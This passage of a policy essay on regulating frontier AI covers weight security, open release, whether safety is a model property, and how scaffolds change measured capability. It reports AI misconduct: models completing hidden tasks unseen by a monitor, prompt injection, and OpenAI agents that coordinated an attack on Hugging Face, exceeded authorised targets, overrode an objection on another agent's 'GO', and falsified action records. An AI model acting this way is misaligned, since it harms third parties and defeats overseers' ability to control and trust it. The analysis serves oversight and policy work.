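A developer that publicly disclosed which machines lack the latest updates, what sets off an alarm and which employees can open the weights file would help thieves. But a statement such as "we protect our weights with industry-leading measures" gives the public no reason for confidence. Companies object to publishing ordinary trade secrets because it would cost them money, but publishing security details could also weaken the protection that the law is meant to secure.

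The usual compromise is to publish a summary, explain why the sensitive parts are redacted, and show the full version in confidence to someone who can judge it. The EU comes closest to this. Signatories of the code send the AI Office a report on each model before it goes on the market, and publish summaries where necessary. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what signatories send the office, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of that part of the code.

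In Illinois the auditor may read everything, but the developer can forbid copying and note-taking, or require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises. State officials receive only a redacted version of the audit report, even if they request it. The act also keeps any unredacted copy they hold out of public records, so the legislature seems to have expected that officials might obtain one, but the act doesn't specify how.

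California allows developers to redact their public accounts of weight security, and the state sees the same redacted version as everyone else unless it opens an investigation. Developers also send private summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, but these cover risks from using models internally, not the risk of theft.

Each confidential filing creates another document that could be stolen. RAND's list of routes to a developer's weights includes less secure copies of sensitive data and vendors with access to information. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to the summaries it holds to staff who need them. Reading the material on the developer's premises, as Illinois allows, is safer than sending copies to several governments, but it makes a thorough review slower.

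RAND's levels could make the public part of the compromise more useful. RAND devised them partly so that companies and policymakers could discuss security without exposing its details. A law could require each large developer to publish one sentence giving the level an outside assessor found it had reached and the date of that finding. The booking company could then at least compare two suppliers. An attacker would learn something from "SL3, March 2026", but far less than from a description of the defences.

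### When the developer publishes the weights

Some developers put their weights online for anyone to download. RAND accepts that guarding particular copies is then pointless, and the EU code's security commitment ends when the weights are published. SB 53 covers only unreleased weights. A company may therefore have broken its own framework if a spy copies its weights, but it breaks no rule on securing them if it publishes equally dangerous weights itself.

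Open release of model weights has benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers and keep its patients' records on site. Nobody can cut off the hospital's access to the model, the way the US government cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Researchers can examine the inner workings of a model they can download, as Goyal and colleagues did in their lie-detection experiments. Start-ups that can't afford to train a large model can build on an open one, which reduces their dependence on a few big developers.

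A developer can't recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. RAND advises developers to decide, before publishing weights, whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. That decision should rest on tests of the model without safeguards, since anyone who downloads it can remove them. The EU code requires signatories to judge the risk acceptable before they make a model available. California asks large developers only to describe how they review their precautions before release.

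Other duties continue after publication. An open licence doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk from the AI Act's rules on evaluation and incident reports, as Arab 48 notes. SB 53 counts making a model available for "modification" or "copying" as deployment, so the developer must still publish a transparency report. People who modify the model afterwards may have duties of their own.

Open models also limit what developers of closed models can achieve by securing their weights. Epoch AI has estimated that open models trail closed ones by about four months, and in October 2026 it put the gap in cyber capability at six or seven months. A criminal who fails to steal the best closed model in spring can probably download a similar one by autumn. In most cases, securing weights therefore delays access to a capability rather than preventing it. The delay could grow if developers stopped publishing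 their most dangerous models. Weights are most worth protecting when no open model can match the model they belong to.

The EU code takes this into account by exempting any model that is less capable than one the public can download. With a gap of four months, the commitment would protect a new leading model during development and for roughly four months after release. The exemption makes sense if capability is a single scale, but a closed model could be worse than an open one at most things and better at designing viruses, and the commitment doesn't specify how to compare them.

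### A secure model with too much access

Even perfect security would only keep the weights away from unauthorized people. The company that sells the booking assistant never has the weights. It pays for access to the model, as the developer intends, and decides which of the hospital's systems the model can reach. If the assistant only needs to move appointments but the company also lets it delete patient records, one mistaken request could erase a patient's history even though the weights are still secure.

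## Whether safety is a property of the model

If the booking assistant erases a patient's history, the cause is a permission that the booking company granted, and no test of the model alone would have revealed it. Some researchers go much further and argue that safety depends so heavily on the setting that it rarely makes sense to ask whether a model is safe. Others have concluded that the law should regulate what people do with models, not the models themselves. If they are right, most of the duties described so far are misdirected.

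### The missing context

Two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, made the best-known version of this argument in March 2024. It is mainly about misuse and has three steps:

1. Whether an output causes harm usually depends on what someone does with it, and where.
2. The model usually has no access to that context, and a person with bad intentions can keep it out of the request.
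3. So most questions about misuse can't be settled at the model, and most defences have to be somewhere else.

Their main example is phishing. In their own small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive emails tailored to a particular person. Such an email might tell a nurse that next week's rota has changed and ask her to open a link. The text is ordinary, and the danger is in the page behind the link. The model never receives that page, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

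Some simple arithmetic shows why better training wouldn't help. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests for an urgent work email comes from a criminal. The odds that a particular request is criminal are:

odds after reading = odds before × (how often criminals send such a request ÷ how often honest users do)

If criminals word their requests exactly as office managers do, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The model has no reason to refuse such requests, so the criminals don't need a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse.

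The company that hosts the model can do better because it sees an account's whole history. Suppose a criminal's requests are of a kind that criminals send twice as often as honest users. One such request raises the probability that the sender is a criminal to only about one in 5,000. If the requests are independent, the probability is about 9% after 10 requests and about 99% after 20. Narayanan and Kapoor also think identifying malicious users afterwards is much easier than building safety into the model. They would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. Developers host most leading models themselves, so this proposal would still impose duties on them.

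They also allow exceptions. They say a model should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, because it is harmful however it is used, and they put memorised copyrighted text in the same category. They originally included sexual images of people who had not consented, until a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether someone consented. They now treat those images as an example of their general rule rather than an exception, but add that refusing to generate any nudes is worth losing the legitimate uses, unlike refusing to write any emails.

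This correction makes the question depend partly on how much refusals would burden honest users. A model can refuse a whole category of requests without knowing the context if few honest people need that help. Detailed help with a dangerous virus may be such a category. Narayanan and Kapoor object that most of a bioterrorist's questions would be about general biology, and that the information is easy to find anyway. The claim that it is easy to find has become weaker since 2024. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a new model concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. That is a developer's judgment, and the laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no clear benefit for novices, but the conclusion is hard to reconcile with the idea that models add nothing.

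Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument also applies, though less strongly, to many accidents, biases and other failures. They still see value in testing, and want testers to look for new kinds of attack that models make possible so that others can prepare defences. They want outsiders to lead this work because a developer might prefer not to know about such attacks. The AI Security Institute's simulated networks are close to what they had in mind.

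### Release and deployment

The machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard reaches a similar conclusion in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024). He distinguishes releasing a model, which means making its weights and code available to others, from deploying it, which means running a system that uses them. He prints the first ten weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B to show that they are only numbers, and argues that they can't harm anyone until someone runs the model on inputs and lets its outputs influence something. He would therefore regulate deployment but not release.

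Howard also doubts that developers can make released weights safe. He cites a version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 72B that was retrained for about 0.03% of the original training time. The retraining changed the model's answer to a question about Taiwan from a claim that it had never been a country to a claim that it is a sovereign state. If so little retraining can change a model's behaviour, a developer can't guarantee how its model will behave once other people have its weights. Howard concludes that a law requiring proof of safety before release would in effect ban powerful open models.

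Howard is right that harm requires deployment, but that doesn't mean the law should ignore release. A criminal who downloads a model and runs it at home is deploying it, and Howard concedes that the law can forbid people to remove safeguards but can't stop them. Nobody can recall the weights once they are released, so the last chance to prevent that deployment is before release. Governments already control who may possess smallpox, even though a sealed vial of it harms nobody.

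Howard's definition of deployment also includes a developer's use of its own model. By that definition, OpenAI had deployed the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, although one of the models involved was not yet on sale. A law on deployment in this sense would cover much of what developers do before they sell a model.

He later updated his article after California's privacy committee gave him information showing that the definition of a "model" in SB 1047 was meant to describe systems. SB 53 uses very similar wording, which helps explain why its definition of a model looks so much like the EU's definition of a system.

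### An older principle

Engineers judged safety in context long before language models existed. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this approach "downstream" safety. Engineers start with a hazard in a particular setting, such as a syringe pump that delivers the wrong dose, and trace it back to possible causes, such as a sticking valve. AI developers mostly practise "upstream" safety, testing a general model for dangerous abilities without knowing how people will use it.

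Their example is a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home it has to limit its force, because it handles frail people who may move unpredictably. In the factory the people at risk are mainly maintenance staff, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. A laboratory could measure how hard the robot grips, but it would need to know who the robot was holding to judge whether that grip was safe.

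Engineers sometimes assess a component without knowing where it will go, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult. One of them advised on a flat motor for electric cars. A manufacturer might fit one to each wheel, one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or motors only at the back. Even with so few arrangements, the analysis was more complex than for a single actual design. Nobody could list all the ways a foundation model might be used.

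They still see a need for upstream work, because some failures have consequences far beyond one setting. A bursting aircraft engine, for example, can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. They put dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and the theft of model weights in this category.

A model that many products share can also make them all fail together. Suppose two hospitals each have a booking assistant that fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. If both run on the same model and every failure comes from it, they fail together about once in 100 days. A health regulator might notice this, but it wouldn't have the power or staff to find out whether the same model had also disrupted train services. McDermid and colleagues would therefore leave particular uses to each sector's regulator and have a national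 AI regulator deal with risks that cross sectors.

The principle that safety belongs to the system is also less favourable to developers than it sounds, because it gives no reason to exempt their training runs. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay by a former risk modeller at the AI Security Institute, takes its title and much of its argument from a book by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. Her "system" includes research, company management, regulators and courts as well as the finished product, and by that definition a developer's training run is part of it.

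### What users can't detect

Two months after Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe replied with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He agrees with many of their points but rejects any blanket rule. He thinks some safety measures make sense at the level of the model while others belong in the system or the setting, and that it takes skill to tell which is which.

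Ball and Ramakrishnan give the clearest example of a risk that belongs with the developer. If a model becomes deceptive during training, that tendency will be present in every product that uses it. The booking company can do little to detect the problem and cannot retrain the model. The user may be the victim, so it would make little sense to rely on rules for users to prevent the fraud. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that researchers disagree about how much deception experiments reveal about real use. They also share some of Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about calling safety a "model property", which is partly why they want to regulate the developer as a whole.

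Even deception is hard to measure in a model by itself. Anthropic tests whether its models can complete a hidden task without a second model, the monitor, detecting it. On one set of tasks, Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. An earlier model succeeded 15% of the time in both settings, but against an older and weaker monitor. The percentages therefore depend on both the model and the monitor, and they measure the model's ability to deceive rather than its inclination to do so.

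### Five risks

*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from LawAI, starts with the harm that a policy should address and then considers where to intervene, with options that include model developers, companies that deploy applications, platforms and end users. The answer varies a great deal between risks:

| Risk | Where to detect it | Where to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | The host's account records; incoming email | Email scanners and lists of malicious sites |
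| Weapons knowledge | The bare model, before release | Training data, the developer's filters, control of the weights |
| Deceptive tendencies | Training and the developer's tests, then logs of real use | Training, backed by limits on what the system can do |
| Biased hiring | The employer's records | The employer's selection process |
| Prompt injection | Attacks on the finished system | Permissions, and a more resistant model |

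Weapons knowledge is the strongest case for intervening on the model itself, since a working recipe for a nerve agent is dangerous in almost any setting. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of several models, then tried to teach them the missing material. These models resisted up to 300 million tokens of retraining, far more than models with safeguards added later. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool.

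Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a similar gap. A developer might have one highly capable agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass a test alone, but the two could be dangerous together. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026), a position paper, recommends combining controls on training data, changes to the model itself and guardrails around the running system, because each fails in its own way when used alone.

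Biased hiring is at the other extreme. Suppose an employer's software invites 30 of 100 men to an interview but only 18 of 100 equally qualified women. The employer has the records that show this, but the developer doesn't. The developer could usefully test the model on pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, but it still wouldn't know which criteria the employer had added or how often a manager overruled the software.

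Developers and the companies that deploy their models share responsibility for prompt injection more evenly. In these attacks, someone plants instructions in material that the model will read. For example, a person posing as a patient might send the booking assistant a message with "cancel every appointment on Tuesday" hidden in white text. Developers can make models less likely to follow such instructions, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on one outside test. But the booking company can already set its software to let the assistant change only the sender's own appointments, so the attack achieves very little even if the model follows the hidden instructions.

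### One model, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, on 1 September 2026. Fable is available to the general public, while Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to people and organisations it has vetted. There are therefore at least two answers to whether "the model" is safe.

The difference is the safeguards. In Fable, a probe monitors the model's internal calculations and flags any traffic that seems related to cybersecurity. A separate model then uses the probe's result in deciding whether to block the conversation. If it does, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces.

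With its safeguards off, Mythos produced full working exploits in 222 of 410 runs on a set of known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Anthropic published no such scores for Fable, reasoning that the safeguards had intervened consistently across its cyber tests, so Fable would perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8. That would no longer be true if someone bypassed the safeguards, which Anthropic describes as extremely difficult but not impossible.

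Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably cite this case as support. Both products use the same weights, but what the public can get from each is very different. Anthropic's vetting also supplies some of the context that the model lacks. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang might ask for the same exploit in the same words, and telling them apart requires finding out who they are.

Yet a company that rents the model couldn't have built these safeguards, because the probe needs access to the model's internal calculations. The dangerous ability is also still in Fable's weights, so anyone who stole them would have Mythos as well. Anthropic therefore ran its cyber tests with the safeguards off, and it has to guard the public model's weights as carefully as the restricted model's.

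Filters without enough context also block harmless work, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for command-line work, and attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. When Anthropic launched the previous pair of models in June, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

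According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests happened while the fallback model was answering. If so, a filter that protects the public from one danger can also make the user more vulnerable to attack, because it switches the conversation to a weaker model.

Other traits probably carry over from one product to the other. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent models. It more often followed instructions to assert things it knew were false, if the harm seemed low. Fable presumably does the same, because the cyber and biology filters don't address this. The model handled harmful requests better with the standing safety instructions on Anthropic's chat site. But the booking company writes its own instructions, so it can't assume that its assistant will behave like the one on Anthropic's site.

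### Regulating uses instead

Some people conclude from the argument about context that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than models. An article in IEEE Spectrum took this position in February 2026. According to *How should AI be regulated?*, an online commentary, the computer scientist Andrew Ng relied on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay to argue against regulating models. The essay doesn't draw that conclusion, and its proposal for monitoring would apply to anyone who hosts a model.

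Regulating how AI is used has advantages. A rule on hiring applies whatever software the employer uses, and many harmful uses, such as fraud, are already illegal. An article in Fortune (2026) adds that no one certifying a system before release can predict every tool it will use or setting it will work in. The article recommends continuous evaluation in real-world use, based on the rules for driving and medicine.

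But legislators who regulate uses must also predict which ones will be risky. If they cover too many uses, the rules can cost far more than duties on a few developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is House Bill 1709, which Texas seriously considered until mid-March 2025. They count proposals with the same basic framework in at least a dozen states.

The bill covered developers, distributors and users of AI, with an exemption for small businesses. Those covered would have had to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any AI system that made decisions with a "material impact" on a consumer's access to services such as healthcare and banking, or to opportunities such as jobs. "Decision" included the small choices leading up to a final one. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm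 decides who sees the post. Their example is a small business, which might have been exempt, but the same reasoning applies to a large one.

The patient with the knee scan would have been an easier case. The booking assistant affects when she gets healthcare, so a large hospital would probably have had to assess it. Many of the questions would have been about how the model works, which the hospital can't inspect and even AI researchers might struggle to explain. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that such burdens would discourage organisations from using AI at all, or leave every decision about it to senior managers, even though new general-purpose technologies spread best when many people experiment with them.

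The number of organisations matters more than the cost to each. If 50,000 of them spent $10,000 a year on assessments, the total would be $500 million, 25 times the $20 million assumed earlier for a duty on frontier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten such developers in the United States. These figures are illustrative, but a rule on uses would have to cost each user very little for its total cost to be lower.

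Some rules on uses are much less burdensome than HB 1709. Utah's requirement that health professionals disclose their use of generative AI is easy to meet. In June 2025 Texas itself enacted a narrower law that, among other things, forbids people to deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. This law doesn't burden an employer who posts a job advertisement. But it also doesn't cover an employer whose software rejects women by accident, which is probably more common than intentional discrimination. A legislature that wants to catch accidental bias has to require employers to check for it, which brings back some of the burden.

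Even a well-drafted rule on how models are used would miss several of the dangers that frontier laws address. It wouldn't deter a spy from stealing a model's weights. It would do little to stop a criminal who is already breaking the law, and it wouldn't help a user detect a deceptive model. It may not apply while a developer is still testing a model that has no customers.

### Duties that survive

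The argument from context does rule out some duties on developers. The law shouldn't require a developer to guarantee that nobody will misuse its model, or to certify that the model is safe for hiring or for booking hospital appointments when the developer doesn't know how the employer or hospital will use it.

The argument that safety depends on the setting in which a model is used is much weaker against duties to investigate and disclose. What a model can do without its safeguards and the tendencies it acquired in training matter to every product built on it, and the developer is usually the only company that can study them before release. The argument is also weaker against the duty to secure the weights, because anyone who steals them can choose where and how to use the model.

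Monitoring accounts requires control of the service rather than knowledge of the model's training, so the duty should fall on whoever runs the service. If another company downloads an open model and sells access to it, that company has the account records, and the developer may have none.

Even a test of the model alone depends partly on context, because a company that later builds a product on the model may give it better tools and more time than the testers did.

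## How a model's capabilities change inside a system

Researchers measure how much a model gains from better tools and more time by keeping the model fixed and changing what surrounds it. Much of what they change is the scaffold (or "harness"), the software that plans the model's steps, calls its tools and manages its memory. A developer tests a model with a few scaffolds, and customers may later build thousands of others. A published score therefore measures the model's performance inside one particular system.

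### Tools and memory

Tools let a model act through the text it writes, as when the booking assistant moves an appointment. They can also compensate for a model's weaknesses. A model that makes slips in long calculations can write a short program to do the arithmetic. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the ARC Prize foundation, gives an example from the foundation's test, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. In a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then one to handle combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

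Memory can matter even more. A long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, so the scaffold controls which parts the model can still see. ARC Prize tested Astra with two scaffolds. The standard one works the same way for every company's models and carries forward the notes the model saves. The other uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense the record when it grows too long.

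| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | With OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different effort settings. With both runs at maximum effort, changing the scaffold added 36 points and cut the run's cost from about $26,000 to $17,000.

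TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet helped spread a misleading comparison. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol had used the standard scaffold. With that scaffold, Astra scores 62.7%, so about two-fifths of the apparent leap came from the change of scaffold.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same two memory features. The official scaffold had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the model also lost its earliest moves. OpenAI sells the features it recommends, but ARC Prize's own measurements of Astra support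 the same conclusion.

ARC Prize keeps the standard scaffold because it allows a fair comparison between companies. For a safety test, though, the higher figure is more relevant, because anyone who builds on Astra, including a criminal, can try to give it a good memory.

### More computation and more attempts

A model can also use more computation on each answer by reasoning for longer. On the standard scaffold, longer reasoning raised Astra's score from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum, although the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the better memory, reasoning effort made almost no difference. Testers therefore can't measure each improvement separately and add up the gains.

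A system can also try a task more than once. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) measured the effect on a set of security challenges. A small model that the researchers had trained for such work solved 7.7% of them with one attempt, and 9.6% when success on either of two attempts counted. Without that training, the same model went from 2.0% to 3.0%.

These gains are smaller than a simple calculation would suggest. If every challenge were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the trained model's success rate with two attempts would be:

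1 − (1 − 0.077)^2 ≈ 14.8%

The shortfall probably arose because most failures were on challenges the model could almost never solve, where a second attempt does not help. Repeated attempts help an attacker mainly with targets the model can already sometimes compromise.

An attacker can usually tell when an attempt has worked, but in many other tasks nobody can check the answers immediately, so the system needs a way to choose between them. Land (2026), an independent researcher, describes a system that does this in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*. The system was applied to an earlier ARC Prize test, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. It used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to produce up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle. Some candidates came from a text version of the grids, others from a picture or from a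 program the model wrote. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then each read all the candidates' reasoning and picked the two most convincing answers.

The system scored 72.9%, the highest verified result when ARC Prize announced it in February 2026. In the closest settings on the same leaderboard, GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 alone scored 37.6%. The third model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 31.1% alone, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). A second example is a system that the company Poetiq built on top of Gemini, which scored 54.0%, about 23 points more than Gemini alone. Land's summary attributes this score to Gemini itself, but his table shows that it belongs to Poetiq's system.

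Land's system beat its best component by 20 points at about twenty times the cost, $38.99 per puzzle against $1.90. The judges accounted for only a minority of the gain. On the public puzzles, they solved seven more of the 167 test items than a majority vote would have. Selection still matters because most candidates often agree on the same wrong answer on the hardest puzzles, so a majority vote would fail. Land built the system in a few months with AI assistance, so a system builder doesn't need a laboratory's resources to get far more out of a model than its developer reported.

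### Whether better models need less help

Land expects the advantage of any fixed system to shrink as models improve, and says that newer models had already narrowed it. If that held generally, scaffolds would matter less each year. Starace (2026) made a similar prediction before testing the idea in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. He ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general office-type tasks that involve searching the web and reading files. The first scaffold was a simple loop of thinking and acting, the second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third wrote a plan and then carried it out.

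The prediction failed. On the harder questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, varied by 28 points depending on the scaffold, while that of GPT-5.5 varied by 6. The 28-point figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault; counting those runs as wrong answers reduces it to 14. The simple loop also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the difference. Even a 14-point difference is enough to move a model across a threshold in a safety framework.

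Starace also cites a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of real software problems with a basic set-up and 62.2% with a better one. Another study he cites compared 33 scaffolds and found that scores varied a great deal while the ranking of the systems stayed fairly stable. A regulator can therefore learn something about which of two models is more capable by testing both with the same scaffold, but it is much harder to tell from that test whether either model has become dangerous.

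Scaffolds may change a model's measured safety less than its capability. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models in four configurations. According to Starace's summary, scaffolds had only small effects when the question format stayed the same. The study had not yet covered cyberattacks or biological weapons, which Gringras names as the most urgent extension.

Individual components can still make an agent less safe. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) gave agents the same tasks with and without a malicious "skill", a third-party add-on meant to help with a particular job. The add-on consistently increased unsafe behaviour, though the agents also behaved unsafely on some tasks without it. A company that sells a booking assistant could choose its model carefully and still make the assistant less safe by installing such an add-on.

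### Models in combination

Developers increasingly train AI systems to split a task among several agents that work in parallel. Small models suit this arrangement because they are cheap to run. Ball and Ramakrishnan think no law should assume that a system of dozens or hundreds of small models is less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computation to train.

Tests of single models would also miss the danger in the other case, where a capable agent is paired with a weaker model that has the dangerous biological knowledge the agent lacks. In general, people can misuse a combination of models even when testers have judged each one safe on its own.

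Both cases are hypothetical, and Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine one developer holding all the models. Duties on the whole company would then help, because it could test the models together. Such duties would help less with a system like Land's, which combined three competitors' products, because none of the three could have tested the combination before it existed.

### Hundreds of agents at Hugging Face

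In the July break-in, agents combined in a way that nobody had designed. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents that it intended to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them began to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. In a post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to a model that OpenAI used only internally.

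The agents divided the work. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. Some joined experiments that could make them fail their own task, because the results would be useful to the rest. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also states that pooling work and computing power took the agents well past what any one of them might have achieved.

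The messages also affected what agents were willing to do. One agent objected in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent continued. Other agents read the messages and declined to take part.

Testing one agent alone could have measured its skill at breaking into systems and its willingness to cheat, but not whether it would recruit hundreds of other agents or drop an objection because another agent told it to proceed. The incident had no control group, so it can't show how much communication between the agents contributed to the outcome.

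The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and many tasks may have been impossible. Of the tasks the agents discussed, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. When OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during the same kind of test, it found that the scaffold and instructions from ChatGPT could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This is the company's own figure, but it suggests that the surrounding system can restrain a model as well as strengthen it.

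### Too many systems to test

If combinations matter, an obvious answer is to test them all before anyone uses them. Suppose that builders can choose from 20 models and 50 tools, and that each system has two different models and three different tools:

pairs of models = (20 × 19) / 2 = 190

sets of three tools = (50 × 49 × 48) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 19,600

possible systems = 190 × 19,600 = 3,724,000

Running one hour-long test on each system, one after another, would take about 425 years. Running the tests in parallel would take less time, but at $168 a run, the median cost in one of AISI's Zero Energy tests, they would still cost about $626 million. One run per system would also be far too few to rule anything out. Adding one tool would create another 232,750 systems to test, and adding one model would create another 392,000. The count excludes differences in instructions, memory, time limits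 and the number of copies of each model.

Most of these systems would not need testing for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to attack a power grid. Two chatbots with a calendar, a currency converter and a weather service are an example. Testers could instead try each model with each tool, which takes only 1,000 combinations, and then add the larger combinations that look most dangerous. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it would miss a danger that appears only with several components unless someone had thought to look for it.

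### Margins, retesting and monitoring

Developers can't test a model in every system it might become part of. The most straightforward way to account for systems they haven't seen is to test with strong scaffolds that give the model good tools, a good memory and plenty of time. Tuning these scaffolds takes skilled work. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks on it for two of the models in its time-horizon study and less for the others. The best scaffold can also depend on the model. On the harder GAIA questions, the team of planner, actor and reviewer beat the simple loop with Anthropic's models but not with Google's or OpenAI's. Testers should therefore try several scaffolds and publish the results for each, as ARC Prize now plans to do with its two.

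Somebody may still build a better scaffold after the model's release. A safety margin allows for this by triggering precautions before a test score reaches the level the developer considers dangerous. For example, a developer might consider 60% on some test dangerous and require extra safeguards from 40%. On the software problems, that 20-point margin would have been too small for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33% with the basic set-up and 62.2% with the better one. A 30-point margin would have been enough, but it would also have required extra safeguards for models that no scaffold could bring near 60%.

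The margin should depend on how hard the testers tried. A developer that has already used several strong scaffolds can justify a smaller margin than one that ran a basic loop. Little evidence supports any exact number. The gains of 23 to 36 points described above come from puzzles and programming, so a developer shouldn't assume the same range applies to biology.

A margin also goes out of date as scaffolds improve, so developers have to retest models that have not changed. A better scaffold doesn't change the weights, so it probably doesn't trigger SB 53's duty to report on a "substantially modified" model. Developers could reasonably retest when a model gets new tools or memory features, when an outsider gets much better performance from the same model, and after a serious incident.

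OpenAI has used what it learned from the Hugging Face incident to build a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet in AISI's simulations, Astra completed unauthorised attacks on outside software in 29.2% of runs. A test based on a past incident mainly shows whether the developer has fixed that problem, and it can miss a closely related one.

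Monitoring has an advantage over all of these because it examines the systems people actually run. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read its models' reasoning, but had not switched them on for the July test. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, so a monitor that relies on that record alone could miss some of what they did.

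Someone also has to act on the alerts. In late May, six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this earlier finding was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule risks needless interruptions to avoid late responses, which is the right choice when agents can break into a company over a weekend.

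A developer can monitor only what passes through its own service, so it can't see what someone does with a downloaded model on their own computer. When a system combines models from several developers, each developer may see only part of what the system does. In Land's system, Google and Anthropic received only the requests sent to their own models. OpenAI's model was the judge, so OpenAI received the reasoning behind every candidate answer, but the official test ran in a mode in which OpenAI retained no data.

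## Dividing duties between model developers and system builders

When several companies supply parts of one system and none of them sees all of it, legislators have to decide which company is responsible for which part. The EU gives some duties to model providers and others to system providers. This only works if people can tell which parts of a system belong to the model.

### Where the model ends

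There is no agreed boundary between an AI model and an AI system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. The paper's conference abstract notes that the AI Act does not define "AI model", even though the Act uses the term to define a general-purpose AI model.

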